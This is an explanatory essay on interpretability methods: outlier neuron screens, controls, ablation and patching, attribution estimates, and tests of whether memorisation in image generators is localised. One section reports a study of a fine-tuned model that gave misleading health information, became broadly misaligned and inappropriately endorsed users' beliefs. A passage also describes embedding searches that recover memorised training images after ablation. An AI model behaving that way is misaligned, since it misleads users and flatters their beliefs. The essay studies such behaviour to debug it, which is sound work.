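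The calculation assumes that an unrelated neuron's activations on all the inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. Ties make chance separation less likely, since inputs on which a neuron outputs zero can't be ranked against each other. The expected number of chance separations is right even if the neurons aren't independent of one another, but the actual number can then vary widely. If neurons come in groups of 100 that always respond alike, most searches will find no chance separations, and an unlucky one will find 100 or more.

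The larger danger is that the behaviour inputs aren't independent. Suppose a researcher has three prompts on which a language model recites training text, all from software licences. If one in 10,000 control inputs is a licence, a set of 1,000 controls has a 90% chance of including none. A neuron that responds to legal wording will then separate the three prompts perfectly from the controls. The figure of 0.003 doesn't rule this out, because it accounts only for coincidence and not for a topic that the examples share.

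Three nearly identical prompts may provide no more evidence than one. If an unrelated neuron has almost the same activation on all three, its chance of having a higher activation on them than on any of 1,000 controls is about 1 in 1,001, as with a single prompt. The expected number of unrelated neurons that do so is again 458. Three examples with different subjects and wording are better than ten versions of the same one.

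### Unusual inputs without the behaviour

An activation can be an outlier because the input is rare, whether or not the behaviour occurs. For example, in *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, to find moments such as fights and traffic accidents in video. They cut each video into clips, usually one second long, and recorded the activations of the MLP neurons in the model's last layer. They standardised 2,048 of these neurons against a reference set of clips from videos with no event, combined them into 32 weighted sums, and scored each clip by how far those sums rose above their reference levels.

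The score usually rose when an event began and fell when it ended. But in one video it also peaked when the camera moved abruptly or the scene changed, without an event. Wei and colleagues explain that such moments were rare in the reference set, so the clip's activations were far from normal and partly matched the pattern for events. The same thing can happen with a single neuron, because a rarely active neuron tends to get a high z-score when it activates, whatever the cause.

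They illustrate this with one failure, so we can't tell how often camera motion causes a false peak. Their data do show how many ordinary clips look unusual for any reason. On the two leading sums, 82.4% of event clips and 10.4% of background clips in videos of violence were more than two units (roughly two standard deviations) from the centre of the reference set. A screen with that cut-off would have a precision of 77% if events made up 30% of the clips, but only 7% if they made up 1%. The full method uses more sums and should do better.

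A rare behaviour may not occur on rare inputs. Carlini and colleagues measured how unusual training images were by their distance from their nearest neighbours according to CLIP. They tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual images from Stable Diffusion and got none. Most of the images they did extract had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, though this is partly because they chose to search among duplicated images. Looking for unusual training images is therefore a poor way to find the ones Stable Diffusion memorised. But Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual images, so this depends on the model.

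Coarse labels make the confusion worse. Suppose a researcher labels whole conversations as deceptive, but only 5% of the tokens in each are deceptive. Neuron A, which responds to deception, is five standard deviations above normal on those tokens and normal elsewhere, so its average score over the conversation is 0.25. If the deceptive conversations are all about finance, neuron B, which responds to finance, might be half a standard deviation above normal on every token. Its average is 0.5, so it outranks A. If deception filled half of each conversation, A would average 2.5 and rank well above B.

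Wei and colleagues faced the same problem, since they knew which videos contained an event but not when it happened. They compared the variation in the neurons' activations instead of the averages. In theory, the event pattern then stays the same however small a share of the clips it fills, provided that the remaining clips resemble the reference set. In a test on fight videos, a random fight clip scored higher than a random background clip 95.3% of the time when every clip in the positive set showed a fight, and 91.7% of the time when 30% did. This rate continued to fall slowly as fights became rarer. But any difference in background between the two sets has more influence as the event becomes rarer.

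A matched control therefore has to share what makes the input unusual. In the video example, the controls would be clips with sudden camera motion but no event. This is hard to do because the researcher has to think of each kind of rare input in advance.

### Getting more examples

One way to get more examples of a rare behaviour is to sample many answers to each query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to measure how often a behaviour occurs. They point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. Many queries that normally lead to a refusal occasionally produced the behaviour, often in fewer than 1% of samples. If a query produces it 0.5% of the time, collecting 20 examples would take about 4,000 samples.

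Twenty answers to one query still come from only one input. A language model computes the same activations on the query's tokens each time, so only activations on the answer's tokens can explain why one sample shows the behaviour and another doesn't. Likewise, the activations of the value neurons that NeMo examines depend only on the prompt, so their z-scores are the same whether or not a particular seed leads the model to copy a training image. Repeated sampling is still useful for language models because answers to the same query with and without the behaviour make closely matched sets.

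A rate of "1 in 1,000" can mean two things. Every query might produce the behaviour once in 1,000 samples, or one query in 1,000 might produce it every time. The share of answers that show the behaviour is the same in both cases, but a screen of the query tokens could find something only in the second. Anyone reporting a base rate should say whether it counts inputs or outputs.

Jones and colleagues also estimate the frequency of behaviours too rare to observe directly. They fit a curve to the ten queries most likely to produce the behaviour and extend it to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten for 86% of the misuse cases. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but when the base rate is low, a tenfold error in it changes precision almost tenfold.

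Another option is to have a language model write examples. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. Typically, 7 to 11 generated examples of one kind of conversation were enough to get half the possible improvement on that kind, but they didn't always help with other kinds. The table shows how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation ranked examples of other kinds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

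| What the probe detects | Generated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For all three, the results transferred better between generated conversations than between real ones. This suggests that generated examples share features that real examples lack, and a neuron screen could pick up those features. Adding more generated examples won't necessarily fix this problem. Probes trained on 590 examples from a language model given only a general description of instruction-following averaged 0.71 on real tests, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the same kinds of conversation as the test data. Checkervarty studied probes that combine thousands of units, so these example counts may not apply to single neurons, though varied examples are probably still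 needed.

Elicited examples can also produce the expected output without the behaviour being studied. *Finding DoRI* describes a search that adjusts the encoded prompt until Stable Diffusion produces a chosen image. With 1,000 steps per image, the search could make the model produce photographs that it had not memorised. The adjusted prompt may have supplied the information that would normally come from memorisation, so neurons flagged on these prompts might respond to the adjustment and have no role in copying.

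Yarkoni and colleagues produced examples that are much closer to normal use. They used prompts such as "Floral iPhone Case" and "blue Unisex T-Shirt", and the T-shirt prompt generated the face of a real person. They also found copied elements in pictures from prompts that users had entered, including "Walter White wall mural". This took 11,400 generated pictures and a good deal of checking by eye, because their automatic search missed some copies.

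If natural examples are scarce, it makes sense to search with the elicited ones and save the natural ones for a test. Suppose a search on elicited examples leaves 10 flagged neurons, and the researcher has 8 natural examples and 8 new controls. The expected number of unrelated neurons that perfectly separate the natural examples from the controls is 10/12,870, or about 0.0008, compared with 36 in a search of all of Llama's neurons. Eight natural examples are therefore enough to check a short list, though too few for a full search. A neuron that scores highly only on the elicited examples probably reflects how the researcher produced them.

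### Testing enough negatives

A researcher can't claim a very low false positive rate after testing only a few ordinary inputs. If the true rate is r, the chance that the screen flags none of n independent negatives is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if the screen flags none of the n negatives, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

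| Negatives tested, none flagged | Upper bound on the false positive rate | Lowest precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

The last column assumes that the screen catches every input with the behaviour. So even with a perfect result on NeMo's 500 ordinary prompts, six out of seven flags could still have been wrong at this base rate.

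The bound rises quickly if there are any false positives. In Majhi and Bagchi's study, flagging any similarity above 0.5 caught 39 of the 61 memorised images and flagged 1 of 2,365 controls. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the observed rates give a precision of 60%. But one flag in 2,365 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 1 in 500, which would lower precision to 24%. The comparison also favours the rule, because memorised images were compared with a median of 21 generated pictures each, and controls with only one.

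The negatives have to be independent, so 30,000 tokens from 300 documents don't count as 30,000 inputs. Majhi and Bagchi, for example, judged each memorised image by the median similarity of its generated pictures, and needed to know how much that median varies for ordinary captions. Pooling pictures from many different captions made the median look three times more stable than it was, because the differences between captions averaged out. That error raised the number of images they detected from 32 to 47. When they instead compared each image with 61 properly generated controls, the number of captions limited how small a p-value could be. The minimum was 1 in 62, and generating more pictures from the same captions would not have lowered it.

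A large sample of ordinary inputs is often quick to run but harder to label. Computing the first denoising steps for NeMo's memorisation score takes about 0.2 seconds per prompt, so 30,000 prompts would take roughly two hours. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, a random sample of that size will contain about 30 inputs with the behaviour. The researcher can count false positives by inspecting only the flagged inputs, but to measure the detection rate they also need to know how many unflagged inputs show the behaviour. Finding those few cases can take far more work than running the screen.

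## Testing whether a flagged neuron causes the behaviour

A neuron can have a z-score of 50 and no effect on the output. To find out whether the neuron affects the behaviour, the researcher has to change its activation and check whether the behaviour changes.

### Why an extreme neuron may have no effect

Later layers may not use the vector that an MLP neuron adds to the residual stream, or other neurons may cancel it. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) gives an example from a model that compares the sizes of numbers. The model's late layers represented size in an orderly way, but changing that representation did not affect the comparison. The representation in layer 5 was less orderly, yet shifting it changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a shift in a random direction.

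A neuron may also respond to whatever prompts the behaviour. If a model makes most of its false statements when users ask about medicine, neurons for medical terms will be unusually active during false statements, even if they do nothing to make the statements false. Other neurons respond to the behaviour's consequences. Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but", a neuron for apologies will be highly active for the rest of the refusal. That activity can't have caused the words before it, though it may influence the words after it. Recording activations only before the behaviour begins excludes responses to its consequences, but not responses to whatever prompts it.

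OpenAI researchers encountered the same problem with sparse autoencoder latents. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many components, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. To explain why a model had started to misbehave after further training, OpenAI had compared it with the earlier version and tested the latents whose activations differed most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that these latents need not cause the behaviour, so the shortlist can omit the ones that do.

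They compared the 100 latents with the largest activation differences to a shortlist based on attribution scores, which estimate how much each latent affects the output. The model they studied had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of replies, each with one acceptable and one misaligned reply to the same prompt, and shortlisted the 100 latents whose attribution scores differed most between the acceptable and misaligned replies. They then raised or lowered each latent and graded the new replies. The attribution shortlist contained more latents that changed the rate of misbehaviour, and the average change was larger. They got the same result with a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

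This is good evidence that activation differences alone produce a poor shortlist. But it doesn't show how much attribution itself helps, because the activation shortlist came from comparing two models, while the attribution shortlist came from comparing two kinds of reply by one model.

### What to put in the neuron's place

The result of an ablation can depend on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Zero is the usual choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model.

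| Replacement | Value used | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | May be far outside the neuron's normal range |
| Mean | The neuron's average on a reference set | May be a value the neuron never takes |
| Most common value | The peak of the neuron's distribution | Needs enough data to locate the peak |
| Resampled value | The neuron's activation on another input | Brings in information from that input |

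Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its activation during the behaviour is 5.5, a z-score of 5. Replacing the activation with the mean removes only the unusual 2.5. Zeroing it also removes the 3 that the neuron contributes on a typical input. If later layers depend on that constant contribution, zeroing the neuron can disrupt the output for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction for attention heads, and treats a large effect from zeroing only as evidence that the model depends on the component in some way.

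The mean can be unnatural too. If a neuron outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 4 on the other half, its mean is 2, which it never outputs. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) therefore proposed using the most common value. They ablated a random half of the attention neurons in several models and measured the remaining performance. In the language model Mistral 7B, next-word accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with the most common value, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero. With activations from random or unrelated text, it fell to between 18% and 27%. In an image classifier, the three constant values did about equally well.

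A causal test is meant to remove the neuron's information, so the replacement activation that does the least damage isn't necessarily the best one. But a randomly chosen half of a model's neurons has no special connection to any behaviour, so when those neurons are replaced, differences between the methods reflect how much disturbance each one adds.

The choice between zeroing a unit and setting it to a mean activation sometimes changes the conclusion. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed the units most sensitive to grammar, accuracy fell about four times as much as when they zeroed random units. When they used a mean activation instead, accuracy fell 7.9% with the grammar units and 5.8% with random units, so most of the contrast disappeared. The two methods gave nearly identical results in five of the models, where the mean was almost zero. The larger effect of random units probably came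 from the other models, especially GPT-2, where the mean was often far from zero.

Other results hardly depend on the replacement value. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. A result that holds for two replacement values is much more convincing than one tested with a single value, and the second test adds little work.

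### Raising and transplanting activations

Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a neuron. To test whether the neuron can also cause the behaviour, the researcher can raise its activation on inputs that don't normally produce the behaviour, preferably by several different amounts. If adding one, two and four standard deviations makes the behaviour steadily more common, and lowering the activation makes it rarer, a chance disturbance is an unlikely explanation. NeMo's neurons met the second condition, since copying declined as their activations were reduced.

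The added activation should stay within the range that the neuron reaches naturally. A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. If the neuron normally peaks at 8, the scaled vector at 800 may overwhelm everything else in the stream, and the change in output is weak evidence of what the neuron does at 8.

A strong effect from amplification also doesn't mean the unit is specific to the behaviour. The most effective latent that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found, which they named the "provocative" feature, raised misaligned replies by 53% in one case and inappropriate agreement with users by 40% in the other. The texts that activated it most were emotionally charged political arguments, and amplifying it made the model aggressive and inflammatory. It can cause misaligned replies, but seems to do so by changing the tone of whatever the model writes.

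Transplanting an activation from one input to another avoids unnatural values. Researchers call this activation patching, and it works as follows.

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The parents" and "The parent".
2. Run the model on both and save the flagged neuron's activation on the singular version.
3. Run the plural version again with the saved activation in place of the neuron's own.
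4. Measure how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes.

If the preference shifts towards "is", the neuron carries information about grammatical number that the model uses. Running the test in the other direction is also useful, because when the model needs two neurons together, disrupting one can have a large effect while restoring it alone has none. When several neurons carry the same information, changing one of them may have no effect in either direction.

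The inputs used for this test should differ from those used to pick the neurons. In an especially demanding version, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected neurons for one reasoning task and transplanted activations on other tasks, leaving out the original task because an effect there would be unsurprising. If the neurons serve a whole domain of reasoning, the transplant should reduce performance more on other tasks in that domain than on tasks outside it.

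### Neurons that control outlier patches

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues ran one of the clearest successful tests on a group of highly active neurons. They studied vision transformers, which divide a picture into small patches and process each as a token. A few patches, usually in plain areas of background, take on extremely large values and attract much of the model's attention. These outlier patches make it harder to see which parts of a picture the model uses.

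*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) uses a search similar to an outlier screen, but ranks neurons by average activation instead of z-score. In a model called OpenCLIP, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation at the outlier patches over many images. They looked only in layers before the outliers appeared and selected the ten neurons with the highest averages, which they call "register neurons".

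They then took each neuron's highest activation in an image, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch, and the other patches lost their extreme values. They could also place several outliers at once and arrange them in the shape of a heart. The same method worked in another model, DINOv2, with 45 neurons.

Two controls make the result more convincing. The researchers moved the activations of random neurons, taking the same number from each layer, and the outlier stayed in place. It also stayed in place when they gave random neurons the high activations of the register neurons. So the effect depended on which neurons were active, not just on high activations in the same layers.

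The researchers also predicted where the outlier would reappear. Many kinds of damage could make an outlier disappear, but few would make it reappear at a patch chosen in advance. Ablation would have been misleading here, because zeroing the register neurons lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, by about 20%. Moving the outliers to an extra token outside the picture left accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the model needs the outliers but doesn't need them to be in the picture.

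This was a relatively easy case because the outliers appear soon after the layers with the register neurons, so little processing in between could cancel the neurons' effect or leave it unused. In a language model, much more processing separates a neuron in an early layer from a false statement or a refusal.

### Random controls and general damage

Ablating any 50 neurons changes a model slightly, so the effect of ablating 50 flagged neurons should be compared with the effect of ablating 50 others. The controls should come from the same layers in the same proportions, because some layers are much more sensitive than others. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used this kind of control. The researchers ablated 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M that have close counterparts in another language model, which sharply worsened Pythia's predictions of ordinary text. They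 also ablated five random sets of 2,672 other neurons, each with the same number per layer as the first set.

Repeating the random selection shows how much the result varies. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablating five random attention heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6% on average, with a standard deviation of almost 6%. A single random set could have suggested a loss of 12% or no loss. The number of random sets also limits how strong a statistical claim can be. If the flagged neurons matter no more than random ones, ablating them still has a one in six chance of doing more damage than ablating any of five random sets. With 99 random sets, the chance is one in 100.

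As with the language units, a stricter control uses unflagged neurons with similarly large activations. If ablating those has the same effect as ablating the flagged neurons, the screen has not singled out the ones that matter for the behaviour.

The researcher also has to check whether the ablation damages the model's other abilities, because a model that can no longer produce coherent text will also stop making false medical statements. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes how ablating a small set of neurons, selected by their activations and gradients, can collapse a model that processes images and text.

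The five maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B pass this check quite well. Zeroing them lowered scores on general tasks by only 1%, compared with 41% on GSM8K. It also lowered scores on plain arithmetic by 60%, so the heads seem to matter more for calculation than for the particular format of GSM8K. The most informative comparisons use tasks about as difficult as the target behaviour. Scores on much easier tasks may stay high after an ablation only because those tasks need less of the model.

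### Estimating effects with gradients

Ablating each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 MLP neurons separately would take 458,752 runs per prompt. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects and test only the most promising neurons. The estimate uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's activation rises slightly:

attribution score = (activation − replacement value) × gradient

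If the replacement value is zero, this is activation times gradient. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the mean instead, so the part in brackets is the activation minus its mean, as in a z-score. The z-score divides that difference by the neuron's standard deviation, while the attribution score multiplies it by the neuron's influence on the output.

| Neuron | Activation | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score | Gradient | Attribution score |
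|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| B | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

An outlier screen with a threshold of 5 would flag A and miss B, although B's estimated effect is 40 times as large. Both parts of the score, activation and gradient, are useful. In the comparison by Shilov and colleagues, groups based on the product of the two explained 9.9% of prompts, compared with 6.3% for the gradient alone and 2.7% for raw activation alone.

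This takes far less computation because one backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a large language model. Attribution patching, an existing method that applies the formula above to transplants, needs two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects of transplanting every one of these activations individually. Kramár and colleagues recommend then testing the highest-scoring neurons with real transplants, which removes false positives but can't recover neurons that the estimate missed.

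The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the current activation to the replacement value. It fails when the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example with a difference of 0.993, which fits this function:

output = 1 − e^(−5x)

Removing x, by changing it from 1 to 0, lowers the output from 0.993 to 0. But the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the attribution score is also 0.034, about 30 times too small. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the gradient at points between 0 and 1 and gets close to 0.993 with enough points.

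The estimate can also miss a neuron whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives a total of 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is ten times too small. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the estimates.

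*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with the effects of real transplants in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components in each, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution. Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change.

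Those figures are mainly for attention heads, and the effects of single MLP neurons may be easier to estimate. Zhang and Wang devised a correction for the curvature that the simple estimate ignores. It reduced errors by 72–90% for attention heads but only 2–7% for neurons recorded after their non-linear function. They interpret the small improvement for neurons as a sign that the output changes almost linearly with these neurons' activations. Adding the scores of several neurons still ignores how they interact.

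Better estimates can also shorten the list of neurons. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which holds parts of the model's non-linear calculations fixed when computing the gradient. The 200 or so neurons it ranked highest were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour on subject–verb agreement. Matching that result with integrated gradients took more neurons.

### Ranking by activation and by attribution

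In 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, built Monitor, an interface that ranks a language model's neurons by activation or attribution and shows a written description of what activates each one. Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* presents it as a way to investigate puzzling behaviour. Monitor's best-known case is a model that says 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

Transluce found active neurons whose descriptions mentioned Bible verses and the 11 September attacks. These neurons might explain why the model said 9.11 was larger than 9.8, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and 11 September comes after 8 September. But they might be active only because "9.11" looks like a verse or a date. An activation ranking can't distinguish between these possibilities, so an attribution ranking, which measures how neurons affected the answer, is more useful. The strongest evidence came from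 switching off neurons of this kind, after which the model could give the right answer.

Highly influential neurons tend to have more extreme activations. In an exploratory experiment on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the neurons with the highest attribution scores had a mean peak activation of 7.95 standard deviations, compared with 4.13 for all neurons. Part of this link arises because the attribution score includes a difference in activation. The peaks also varied so much among the top neurons that an outlier screen would miss many of them. The standard deviations came from the other tokens in the same prompt, so the figures aren't directly comparable with z-scores from a reference set.

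Changing the 100 highest-ranked neurons in that experiment shifted the model's preference between two answers by 11.06 units, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. This confirms that the scores can identify influential neurons, but it is weak evidence that those neurons have a special role. Even if every neuron had random weights, some would have large gradients by chance, and sorting hundreds of thousands of neurons by gradient would put them at the top. A more demanding test would replace the random control neurons with neurons that score equally high for a different answer.

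### Groups in which no single neuron is necessary

A neuron can contribute to a behaviour even if ablating it changes nothing. Consider two neurons, each with an activation of 1, that feed into a function whose output is the smaller of their sum and 1. The sum is 2, so the output is 1. Ablating either neuron leaves the sum at 1 and the output unchanged. The gradient is 0 for both neurons, so attribution scores based on it are also 0. Ablating both reduces the output to 0.

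The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an" work in a similar way. The team searched ten million prompts for neurons that often scored highly together, without looking for this behaviour in particular, and then tested the resulting groups on other prompts. The method produced thousands of groups, including ones for closing brackets, adding numbers and choosing between "is" and "are".

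To test the "an" group, they used 8,000 prompts that ended in "an" and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after each change, which is zero if the predictions are identical. If the model had been certain of the next word, a value of 0.05 would mean the word still had a probability of 95%, and a value of 5 would mean its probability had fallen below 1%.

| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence |
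|---|---|
| Ablate the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Ablate six random neurons | Close to 0 |
| Ablate all MLP neurons except four "always on" ones | 3.15 |
| Ablate all MLP neurons except the six and the four "always on" ones | 0.053 |

Keeping ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in these six layers was enough to leave most predictions almost intact. The six neurons mattered less when the rest of the sentence already determined the next word, as in "to give you an", where the model still predicted "example".

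Ablating the six neurons did more damage than ablating nearly all the neurons in their layers, possibly because other neurons in those layers promote words that don't start with a vowel, and their effect dominates when only the six are missing. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) warns that this kind of opposition can make tests that keep only a few components look too successful. In separate experiments, the model's original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the researchers zeroed everything outside the selected components, but in only 3% when they replaced those activations with ones from other inputs. The rate was higher with zeroing because it removed the components that opposed the prediction.

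Shilov and colleagues used zeroing throughout, so their figure of 0.053 could be too favourable. KL divergence reduces this risk somewhat, because it also rises if the model becomes more confident. Repeating the test with mean or resampled activations would show how much the result depends on zeroing.

To see how the six neurons work together, the team ran 100 prompts with each possible subset of them left active and nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers switched off. The neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect by itself.

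| Which of the six neurons were active | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| All except the layer 14 neuron | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.65 |
| All except the layer 14, layer 5 and layer 12 neurons | 2.20 |
| Only the layer 14 neuron | 0.68 |
| Only the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron alone restores most of the behaviour, but a researcher who ablated only that neuron would see almost no change and might conclude that it plays no part. Shilov and colleagues compare the group to redundant voting, in which the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace one another. These single ablations were run with the rest of the layers already off. In the intact model, other neurons could also compensate, so an ordinary ablation test would be at least as likely to miss the layer 14 neuron.

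Other groups of neurons have no such backup. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A large effect from ablating one neuron is therefore informative, but a small effect may mean either that the neuron is irrelevant or that others can compensate for its removal.

In a more extreme case, reported in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating a unit that distinguished function words such as "the" from content words such as "table" had almost no effect. The model used the distinction, but many other units carried the same information. The researchers recommend removing the direction that these units share in the model's activations, which removes the information from all of them at once.

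Another solution is to ablate a neuron's possible substitutes first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this idea to backup heads in GPT-2, which are attention heads that take over when others fail. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone placed a backup head above another head only 60–75% of the time, depending on the value used to replace the ablated head's output. Measuring each head's effect after ablating others raised this to 94–97%.

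A researcher can start by ablating all the flagged neurons together. If the behaviour stops, they can then switch neurons back on in different combinations. Six neurons have only 64 combinations, which are easy to test in full, but 20 have more than a million, so the researcher has to sample them. If switching a neuron back on restores the behaviour in many of the combinations tested, that neuron contributes to the behaviour, even if ablating it alone has no effect.

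## Testing whether the behaviour is located in those neurons

Ablating a neuron can stop a behaviour even if the behaviour isn't located there. The neuron may belong to only one of several routes to the behaviour. Or it may be one of many neurons with nearly identical activations, and ablating any of the others would also have stopped the behaviour.

Suppose neuron A makes an image generator reproduce a photograph when given its caption, and neuron B does the same for a different wording. A researcher who ablates A and tests only the caption will see copying fall from 100% to zero and miss that the other wording still produces the photograph. Or suppose neurons C and D have the same activation on every input, and each contributes half of an effect. A search that returns only C looks successful because ablating C halves the effect, but ablating D would also halve it.

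Comparing the flagged neurons with random ones will rarely reveal either problem, because a random sample from thousands of neurons is unlikely to include B or D. The researcher has to look deliberately for other routes and stand-ins.

### Copying after the ablation

*Finding DoRI* searches for other ways to make Stable Diffusion generate the images that NeMo had apparently removed. The search adjusts the prompt's embedding, which consists of 77 vectors containing 59,136 numbers in all, and leaves the ablated model unchanged.

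1. Start with the embedding of the memorised image's caption.
2. Add random noise to the memorised image and have the model predict that noise.
3. Calculate how a small change in each of the 59,136 numbers would affect the prediction error, and adjust them all to reduce it.
4. Repeat with fresh noise.

The researchers then generated ten pictures from the adjusted embedding. They counted an image as reproduced if at least one picture had an SSCD similarity to it above 0.7. The table gives the results for verbatim prompts and for images that the model had not memorised.

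| Steps of adjustment | Memorised images reproduced after NeMo's ablation | Non-memorised images reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 0% |
| 25 | 94% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 0–2% |
| 100 | 100% | 8% |
| 150 | 99% | 25% |

After 50 steps, the average similarity to the training image was 0.91, about the same as before the ablation. NeMo's stricter setting, which ablates more neurons, only lowered the share of images reproduced to 88%. In Stable Diffusion v2.0, the share rose from 6% with the original captions to 100% with adjusted embeddings.

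The search also worked when it started from random numbers instead of near the caption. One step reproduced none of the images, but 50 steps again reproduced 99% of them.

### Could the search have created the images?

An embedding of 59,136 numbers is large enough to describe a picture, because the model represents a picture internally with only 16,384 numbers. The search might therefore have encoded the image in the embedding, as it does for non-memorised photographs when given 1,000 steps.

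The right-hand column of the table shows the control for this objection. With 50 steps, the search reproduced almost no non-memorised images (*Finding DoRI* gives 0% in one table and 2% in another). Reproducing them reliably took about 500 steps. The choice of 50 is a judgement call, because the average similarity for non-memorised images had already risen from 0.17 to 0.48 by that point. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that choice, because after ten steps the search had recovered 79% of the memorised images and none of the others.

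A second control used pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated from ordinary captions. The search still needed about 200 steps to reproduce them, so memorised images are easier to recover than other pictures the model can generate.

The result for template prompts is less clear. After NeMo's ablation, 50 steps of adjustment raised the share with a copied foreground from zero to 35%, compared with 7% for non-memorised images.

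### One trigger among many

NeMo's neurons output zero throughout these tests, so the copied image must come from the rest of the model or from the embedding, and the controls make the embedding an unlikely source. This rules out the claim that the image is stored only in NeMo's neurons. It is compatible with the view of Hintersdorf and colleagues that those neurons trigger copying and other parts of the network carry it out, in which case the search found other triggers after the ablation removed one.

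How serious this is depends on how the researcher defines the behaviour. If the behaviour is copying an image when given its caption, ablating NeMo's neurons has a large effect, though a fifth of the images still appear. The ablation changes almost nothing if the behaviour is being able to produce the image at all. *Finding DoRI* also reports that a search for new text prompts that would bring the images back after ablation found none. The adjusted embeddings don't correspond to anything a user could type. The ablation may therefore be useful protection when people can only enter text, but much weaker when they can download the model.

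The researchers argue that memorisation isn't local at all. For one memorised image, they made 100 embeddings from different random starting points, and each reproduced the image. They then ran every embedding with the same starting noise and measured how much the activations in each layer differed between embeddings. The differences were about as large as those between prompts for 100 different memorised images.

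This variation is less surprising in the value layers that NeMo examines, because their activations come directly from the embedding. The researchers found comparable variation in the rest of the network, which is more informative because different embeddings could have led to similar activations there before the model produced the same picture.

They also ran NeMo on each of the 100 embeddings and compared the resulting lists of neurons, measuring overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. In the first value layer, the average overlap was about 0.6. Two equally long lists with that overlap share three-quarters of their neurons, which is fairly consistent. In the other layers the overlap was above 0.8, but this figure is inflated because a layer counts as perfect agreement when neither list contains any of its neurons. However, the lists for different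 images overlapped about as much as the lists for one image, so the lists can't show where any particular image is stored.

The behaviour could still be located in a small set of neurons elsewhere. NeMo searched only seven value layers, and many different embeddings could activate the same few neurons in a later part of the network.

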